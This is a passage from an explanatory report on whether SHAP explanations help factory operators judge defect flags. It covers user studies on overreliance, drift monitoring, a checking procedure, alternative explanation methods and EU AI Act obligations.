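*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) examines how people respond when a model disagrees with them. In the study, 283 online participants predicted whether students would drop out of university. In each of 15 cases, they made a first choice, saw the model's suggestion and then made a final choice. Participants were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% after seeing the suggestion, which made them about as accurate as the model alone (about 73%).

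One group saw SHAP values in a bar chart, and another read a text description of them. When the model's answer differed from a participant's first choice, the odds that the participant switched to it were about five times as high with the bar chart as with no explanation, and about six and a half times as high with the text. Both estimates are very uncertain. The comparison is also imperfect because the group without explanations took part in an earlier round, where the researchers wrote the suggestions in advance instead of using a real model.

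A useful explanation should make people switch to the model's answer more often when the model is right than when it is wrong. The table shows how often they switched when they disagreed with the model.

| Explanation | Prior experience with AI | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | Yes | 53.0% | 59.0% |
| Text | No | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text | Yes | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| All groups, including no explanation | Mixed | 48% | 34% |

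People with AI experience who saw the bar chart followed the model slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Text explanations persuaded people without AI experience about equally well whether the model was right or wrong. These are descriptive figures for small subgroups, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of any clear improvement in judgement.

Participants often barely looked at the explanations. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and explanation together. The researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation as an attention test, and 87% of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test missed it. The model agreed with everyone's first choice in the case they used for this test, which gave people little reason to read the explanation. Across the study, people took about half as long over their final choice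 when the model agreed with them. An operator who already suspects that a part is bad may likewise accept the flag without reading the explanation.

### Understanding the chart

Some people need help reading a SHAP chart. In the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, several cardiovascular healthcare professionals at first found the axis labels and units unclear. After a short explanation, most found the chart intuitive, and they particularly liked its bars and colours. They also asked for normal ranges beside the readings, which supports showing the range for good products in a factory display.

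The form of the explanation can matter more than the calculation behind it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, among medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood and trusted the simpler method more, but this seems mostly because they preferred text to charts. Such ratings can help a designer choose a format, though they don't show whether people will notice a wrong prediction.

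Lukassen and colleagues used two language models to turn SHAP values for predictions of household electricity use into short texts. They tested whether the texts helped with five tasks, such as estimating how far off a prediction was. The texts did not improve accuracy on any of the tasks. When the inputs were unlike the training data, the texts made unreliable predictions harder to spot.

In this study, the same two language models stood in for non-expert readers, so the results are a reason to test such texts on operators, not evidence of how operators would react. Even so, checking that a text matches the SHAP values, as some text-writing systems do, does not test whether it helps anyone decide.

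A display might reduce overreliance by asking operators for their own judgement first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports an experiment in which clinicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction. Seeing an explanation before forming their own opinion made people rely on the model more. But Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it. This reluctance would protect them from some of the model's mistakes but could also make them reject good advice.

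### What carries over to a production line

None of these experiments tested operators using SHAP values to judge flags based on sensor readings. The fraud and loan studies used the right kind of data and charts, but their reviewers could inspect only the data, while factory workers also have the product in front of them. The Siemens study tested the right kind of worker, but with an explanation that was much easier to verify than SHAP values.

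SHAP is more likely to help on a line if each explanation leads to a physical check. For the sensor housing, a high oven temperature could prompt a leak test of the seal. The crimping display could point the operator to a particular fault to look for in the connection, such as missing strands. The check would settle whether the flag was right, and the SHAP values would only help choose which check to do. This might reproduce some of the benefit seen at Siemens, but it still needs a trial.

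The Siemens workers also inspected every board, including those that the model had passed. If a factory shows explanations only for flagged products, those explanations can only help operators correct false alarms, not find defects that the model missed.

An explanation can save money even if it only makes operators agree with the model more often. In the earlier example of 10,000 products, the model raised 200 flags, of which 90 were correct. Suppose operators scrap 80% of flagged products, whether or not the flag is right, and an explanation raises this to 90%. They catch 9 more defects and scrap 11 more good products. This saves money if a missed defect costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a scrapped good product, and Greif and colleagues assumed it costs 200 times as much for moulded parts. But at that ratio the factory would save even more by telling operators to scrap every flagged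 product, without any explanation.

A factory could find out whether SHAP improves judgement by randomly showing operators the explanation with some flags and only the risk score with others. It would then need to test every flagged product, including those that operators chose to scrap, and compare how often operators in each condition followed correct flags and overruled false alarms. The Siemens experiment included only five model mistakes, whereas a line with a low threshold for flagging would soon produce hundreds of false alarms.

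## What can be guaranteed once explanations run on a production line?

Some properties of a SHAP explanation follow from the formula and hold for every product. Others depend on the model, the background data and the state of the line, so they are reliable only while someone keeps checking them. Engineers may also draw conclusions from an explanation that SHAP doesn't support.

| Statement | Does it hold? | How to find out |
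|---|---|---|
| The base value and the SHAP values add up to the model's output | Always | Add them up |
| TreeSHAP gives the same values for the same model, product and background data | Always | Run it twice |
| The model is accurate on the products now on the line | Only if checked | Test it on later batches |
| The top features stay the same with new background data or a retrained model | Only if checked | Repeat the explanation |
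| The background data resemble current production | Only if checked | Compare them with recent products |
| The top feature caused the defect | SHAP cannot tell | Run an experiment |
| The threshold for a flag is safe | SHAP cannot tell | Compare the costs of false alarms and missed defects |
| The model is wrong about this product | SHAP cannot tell | Test the product |

Checking the sum is an easy way to test the display. If the numbers on the screen don't add up to the prediction beside them, the software may be mixing log-odds with percentages or showing an explanation from an older model.

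The SHAP calculation doesn't use the threshold for flagging a product. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 2% flags many more products but leaves every SHAP value unchanged, so a plausible explanation is not evidence that the threshold is good.

### A loose cable and a tidy explanation

Suppose a loose cable makes a pressure sensor read 0 bar while the press seals a housing at its normal 5 bar. The model has learned that housings sealed at very low pressure nearly always leak, so it gives this one a 97% risk of leaking. The base value is 2%, and the SHAP values are +94 percentage points for pressure, +1 for oven temperature and zero for everything else. The housing is sound, but the operator sees it flagged as high-risk, with low pressure as the obvious reason.

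Every number on the display correctly describes the model. A real loss of pressure would have produced the same record, prediction and SHAP values, so nothing calculated from that record can distinguish it from a sensor fault, but a second gauge or a leak test can. The opposite fault is harder to notice. If the sensor sticks at 5 bar while the real pressure falls, the model raises no flag, so nobody looks at an explanation.

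SHAP can help explain a model's mistakes once someone knows which predictions were wrong. In *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jutte and Odyurt (2026) trained a neural network to recognize, from electric current readings, whether a small computer was running normally, had a faulty fan or had an unsteady power supply. The network examined 100 consecutive readings at a time and was right in 83.8% of cases. Jutte and Odyurt divided the signal into five components, including its average level and sudden peaks, and calculated a SHAP value for each.

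The level had the most influence, and its SHAP values dropped where the network made mistakes. Many of the mistakes occurred where the levels for a normal computer and one with a faulty fan overlapped. Jutte and Odyurt guessed that a longer stretch of signal would let the network tell the two apart. Accuracy rose to 87.9% with 200 readings and to 92.3% with 400. However, they needed the correct answers to find the mistakes, and a developer could have tried longer stretches without SHAP.

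### When the line changes

Drift is a change over time in the process or its data that makes a trained model less reliable. *Detection of concept drift for quality prediction and process control* lists machine wear and differences between material batches as sources of drift in injection moulding, and states that drift will occur sooner or later. *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* tested algorithms that manufacturers commonly use on 36 months of industrial data, and the accuracy of every one fell strongly as drift increased.

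Pelosi, Cacciagrano and Piangerelli (2025), in *Explainability and Interpretability in Concept and Data Drift*, distinguish two kinds of drift. If X stands for a product's readings and Y for its outcome, then between two times t₁ and t₂

data drift: P(X) at t₁ ≠ P(X) at t₂

concept drift: P(Y | X) at t₁ ≠ P(Y | X) at t₂

Data drift is a change in the sensor readings. For example, a new sealing tool that presses slightly harder shifts the pressure readings, perhaps into a range with few products in the training data. Concept drift is a change in how the readings relate to defects. A new supplier's sealant might fail at an oven temperature that the old one tolerated, even though the sensor readings are the same as before. A new recipe can cause both kinds of drift at once.

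Drift also varies in timing, and Pelosi and colleagues list four patterns. Sudden drift can follow a switch of supplier. Gradual drift occurs when the factory uses up old material alongside new, so the old and new relationships are both present for a while. Incremental drift moves the process in small steps, as tool wear does. Recurrent drift alternates between known states, as when a line switches back and forth between two recipes.

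Knowing when a fault occurred can help engineers correct it. At SICK, Gerling and colleagues used a scatter plot of the readings in production order to find that one measurement error had come in two waves, the second of which was still under way. The engineers asked the responsible staff what had changed recently, found a solution and corrected the production process. A global importance score for the whole period would have shown only that the reading mattered.

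Old background data can make an explanation misleading even when the model is still right. In the sensor-housing example, the oven was hot for 8 of the 100 background housings and the air was humid for 20. Suppose a new recipe uses a hot oven for every housing, and humid air is as common as before. The model still predicts a 50% risk for heat and humidity together and 0% otherwise, so its average prediction on the line is now 10%. The table shows two explanations, in percentage points, of the prediction for a housing made in humid air.

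| Background data | Base value | Temperature | Humidity | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 2 | +27 | +21 | 50 |
| New recipe | 10 | 0 | +40 | 50 |

With the old background data, the display gives the line's usual risk as 2%, a fifth of the true figure, and attributes most of this housing's extra risk to a temperature that every housing now shares. With the new data, it correctly shows that humidity distinguishes this housing from the others. The version of TreeSHAP that uses counts stored in the trees has no separate background data to replace, so its base value reflects the old products until the factory retrains the model.

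New background data cannot fix concept drift. If the new recipe includes a sealant that tolerates heat and humidity, the true risk might be 1%. The model would still predict 50%, and SHAP would correctly divide that wrong prediction among the features.

### Watching SHAP values for drift

Seiffer, Ziekow, Schreier and Gerling, from the group behind the SICK studies, also proposed using SHAP values to detect drift, with the stated aim of improving the prediction of manufacturing errors. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of IARIA's *DATA ANALYTICS 2021*.

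The usual drift detectors require labels showing which predictions were right. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) cites two popular ones, ADWIN and the Page-Hinkley test, but notes that labels are often unavailable while a model is in use. A common substitute is to monitor the predictions and raise an alarm when their distribution changes. On a production line, labels do arrive, but late, sometimes only at final inspection.

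SHAP values are available immediately, and they can reveal changes that checking each reading separately would miss. Suppose that of every 100 sensor housings, 8 come from a hot oven and 20 go through humid air, with 4 doing both. The factory then reschedules the line so that all 8 housings from the hot oven go through humid air. The totals are still 8 and 20, so the temperature and humidity histograms don't change. But the number of housings with a SHAP value of +27 for temperature doubles from 4 to 8. The average predicted risk also doubles, from 2% to 4%, so an alarm on the predictions would detect the change too. The SHAP values additionally show that temperature and humidity are involved and conveyor speed is not.

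They also reduce pointless alarms. A factory that tests 1,000 stable readings for change, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, can expect about 50 false alarms each time it runs the tests. A reading that the model never uses has a SHAP value of zero, so a change in it raises no alarm.

The difficulty is concept drift. For a fixed model and fixed background data, SHAP values depend only on the readings. If the new sealant fails more often but the readings look the same, the SHAP values will too. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions* (2025) therefore holds that nobody can detect such a change without new labels. With labels, SHAP can help. The study simulated two features, x₁ and x₂, whose distribution stayed the same while the outcome changed from x₁² × x₂ to x₁ × x₂², each with random variation added. It trained one model on the old outcomes and another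 on the new ones. The SHAP values of the two models differed clearly, which revealed a change that could not be seen in the feature distributions.

The two later studies below report encouraging results on early warnings, though only one used sensor data and neither took place on an inspection line. *SHAP-Based Framework for Temporal Detection of Sensor Drift in Gas Sensor Arrays* calculated SHAP values batch by batch for a set of gas sensors that drifted over time. The importance of several sensors changed while accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed stable. The study presents this change as an early warning, but it could also be a false alarm, because a model can shift its reliance between two good sensors without getting worse.

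*DriftGuard* (2026) reports that changes in SHAP values helped identify why supply-chain forecasts drifted and guided repairs better than forecast errors alone. On a production line, such a change would point the engineer to the reading to investigate, but would not show whether the process or the sensor had changed.

The survey *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) leaves open which drift detectors are most informative in manufacturing. According to the survey, a factory can respond to a real alarm by updating the model in small steps or retraining it completely. Either can make earlier explanations out of date. In a simulation in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022), SHAP values changed drastically as a simple model kept learning from drifting data, and the paper warns that a single update can invalidate them.

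### Is there time to explain every product?

Speed is rarely an obstacle for boosted trees. Senoner and colleagues calculated the SHAP values for Hitachi ABB's 957 training batches in about one second, or roughly a millisecond per batch. A 10-second injection-moulding cycle leaves ample time for a calculation that takes milliseconds.

Explaining a neural network's predictions can be much slower because the software has to sample coalitions. Hwang and colleagues reported about ten seconds per case for repeated runs, which would take up the whole moulding cycle. Explaining fewer, larger units can reduce the time. Jutte and Odyurt used five signal components, which form only 32 coalitions, so they could calculate exact values. This wouldn't be practical with 100 separate readings because they would form far too many coalitions. A factory can also limit explanations to flagged products.

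TreeSHAP is also fast enough for repeated checks. Explaining one product with 5 background samples and 20 retrained models takes 100 calculations, or about a tenth of a second at the Hitachi rate. Training the 20 models takes longer, but the factory can do that in advance.

### A checking procedure

A factory can work through the following checks before it shows explanations to operators, and again after any change of tool, supplier or recipe.

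1. **Test the model on later batches.** Train it on older products and test it on newer ones, keeping each batch whole. A random split would have put products from the same wave of SICK's measurement error into both sets, and the model could then have looked accurate by recognizing a wave it had already seen. Calculate recall, precision and cost at the threshold the line will use. Once the model is running, fully test a random sample of both flagged and unflagged products. If operators scrap every flagged part untested, nobody will learn which flags were false alarms.

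2. **Repeat the explanations.** Draw several new background samples from recent production and retrain the model on resampled data. SHAP rankings can vary considerably between such runs, so decide beforehand how often a reading must be among the top three to appear on the display.

3. **Plant a known fault.** First copy the record of a good product, overwrite one reading with a bad value that is known to cause failures, and check that the model raises a flag and the explanation points to that reading. This tests the software. Then make a few parts with one setting deliberately wrong, which also tests the sensors and the data connection. Finally, disconnect a sensor. The system should report a missing or impossible reading before the model turns it into a confident flag.

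4. **Have an engineer review the top features.** The engineer should ask what each reading measures, whether it could plausibly affect the product, and whether it might stand in for something else. A serial number or a reading taken after the defect occurred should not survive this step in a model meant to prevent defects.

5. **Confirm any change to the process by experiment.** At Hitachi ABB, the experiment reversed the order of importance that SHAP had given to the two processes. Where possible, assign products at random to the old and new settings and run both over the same period.

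6. **Log the versions.** For each flag, store the readings, the prediction, the threshold and the SHAP values. Also record which model, training data, background data and software produced them, along with any random seed. Without these records, an engineer who investigates a customer's complaint six months later cannot reproduce the explanation that the operator saw.

Gerling and colleagues give several examples of what an engineer's review can add. In one, engineers had already optimized a line at SICK so thoroughly that they could find no more quick improvements. The model predicted failures well, but no single reading stood out. Someone who knew the product then looked at the first of the model's trees and noticed a feature that the software had calculated from the records, the time a product spent between two stations. Far too many products failed if that time was under five hours.

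The quality engineer knew that workers applied glue at the first station, which suggested that the glue needed longer to set. For another product, a similar feature showed that parts were much more likely to fail the next check unless they cooled for about eight minutes after a heat test. In both cases, engineers supplied the physical reason for the model's pattern. SHAP could credit the waiting time only because the software had already calculated it.

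A plausible reason still needs testing with the experiment in step 5. Products that moved on within five hours may have come from busy shifts, when other things also went wrong. When Gerling and colleagues published their results, SICK was still evaluating a rule for a longer rest.

### Alternatives that promise more

Three alternatives offer firmer guarantees than SHAP, each at a price.

| Alternative | What it guarantees | What it costs |
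|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold rule | Anyone can see exactly why it rejected a product | Misses combinations or rejects more good products |
| Interpretable model | The explanation is the model itself | Often some accuracy |
| Logic-based explanation | The named readings are enough for the prediction | More computation, and sometimes a long list of readings |

Factories already use fixed threshold rules. *Predicting Machine Errors based on Adaptive Sensor Data Drifts*, by Soller, Hölzl and Kranz, describes industrial machines whose alarms depend on limits set from experience. Engineers can use a model to help choose such a limit, then run the line without the model. For the error that came in waves at SICK, products with readings between 21 and 29 were most likely to fail, so Gerling and colleagues suggested letting through only products with a reading of 20 or less.

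A fixed rule that checks only one condition can discard good parts needlessly when a defect needs two. If the model for the sensor housings is right, about 2 of the 100 background housings will fail, both from the group of 4 with a hot oven and humid air. Rejecting every housing from a hot oven catches both but discards 6 good housings. A rule that also requires humid air still catches both and discards only 2 good ones. With dozens of readings, engineers are unlikely to find every such combination by hand. Drift can also make a fixed rule outdated, just as it can a model.

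An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, can include a few combinations of features and still fit on one page. The operator sees the comparisons that led to the flag, so nobody has to choose background data or divide credit among features. Jutte and Odyurt note that such models often perform worse than more complex ones. A factory can measure that loss in money on its own later batches, and may find that it is small. A readable model is not necessarily causal. A one-split tree trained on the earlier sealing-pressure records would attribute defects to high pressure, just as SHAP did.

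By contrast, Gerling and colleagues' tool draws a small surrogate tree that imitates a complex model and gives only approximate rules. Even a close imitation can be deceptive. In *Morphological Image Analysis and Feature Extraction for Reasoning with AI-based Defect Detection*, Zhang, Cosma and colleagues (2023) investigated why an image model missed or misclassified some of 366 defects on wind-turbine blades. SHAP could not handle that model, which outlines defects in a photograph, so they trained 200 decision trees on the colour, shape and size of each defect.

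The trees reproduced the model's successes and failures perfectly when a leaf could contain a single defect. When each leaf had to contain at least five, the score fell to 75.9%, where 50% is no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues scored the trees on the same defects used to train them, so the perfect score may be mostly memorization.

Logic-based explanations make an exact statement about the original model. Létoffé and colleagues describe two kinds. An abductive explanation is one of the sets they use to define relevance, with just enough readings to guarantee the prediction. A contrastive explanation is a set of readings that could change the prediction if they took other values while the rest stayed the same, with none to spare. For numerical predictions, the engineer can choose a tolerance δ and count a prediction as unchanged if

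|new prediction − original prediction| ≤ δ

Suppose the model for the sensor housings flags any predicted risk above 20%. For the flagged housing, the only abductive explanation is temperature and humidity together, because the pair guarantees the flag at any conveyor speed and neither reading does so alone. The two contrastive explanations are temperature alone and humidity alone, because either a cooler oven or drier air would remove the flag. Every abductive explanation must include at least one reading from each contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so software can compute either list from the other. For a single decision tree, software can find all the contrastive explanations efficiently.

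Abductive explanations are harder to compute for boosted trees. Checking only recorded products is a shortcut, but the guarantee then covers only those products. The full guarantee can be stricter than a factory needs because it also covers combinations of readings that never occur on the line, and an abductive explanation may have to list many readings to rule those combinations out.

Even an exact guarantee applies only to the model. For the housing with the loose cable, a logic-based explanation might correctly show that a pressure reading of 0 bar is enough for the model to flag the housing, even though the housing is sound.

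Linking a model to engineering knowledge might bring explanations closer to causes. In November 2026, Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* described a project, funded by the US Department of Energy, that connects neural networks to linked engineering rules. One rule is that moving a welding electrode too fast can leave pores in the weld. If the neural network finds pores in a photograph, the system can follow the rule back to the electrode's speed and suggest a setting for the welder to check.

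The researchers are building the system around two cases, weld inspection at a Pennsylvania manufacturer and balancing work on a General Motors assembly line, and have not yet reported results. The rules could give a physical reason for a defect, which SHAP does not, but several settings can cause pores, so someone would still have to check which one caused them in a particular weld. Experts would also have to write the rules and update them as the line changes.

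### Does the EU AI Act require an explanation?

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not require a manufacturer to explain why a model rejected a part. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to people significantly affected by certain decisions, such as those about jobs or credit. Ordinary product inspection is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

However, a model may count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that needs an independent safety assessment under EU law. It may also count as high-risk if the factory uses it to evaluate individual workers, for example by tracing defects to the people who made the parts. Article 13 then requires the system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly, but it does not prescribe SHAP or any other method. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025,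 so a manufacturer should check the current consolidated text, including the dates the high-risk rules take effect.
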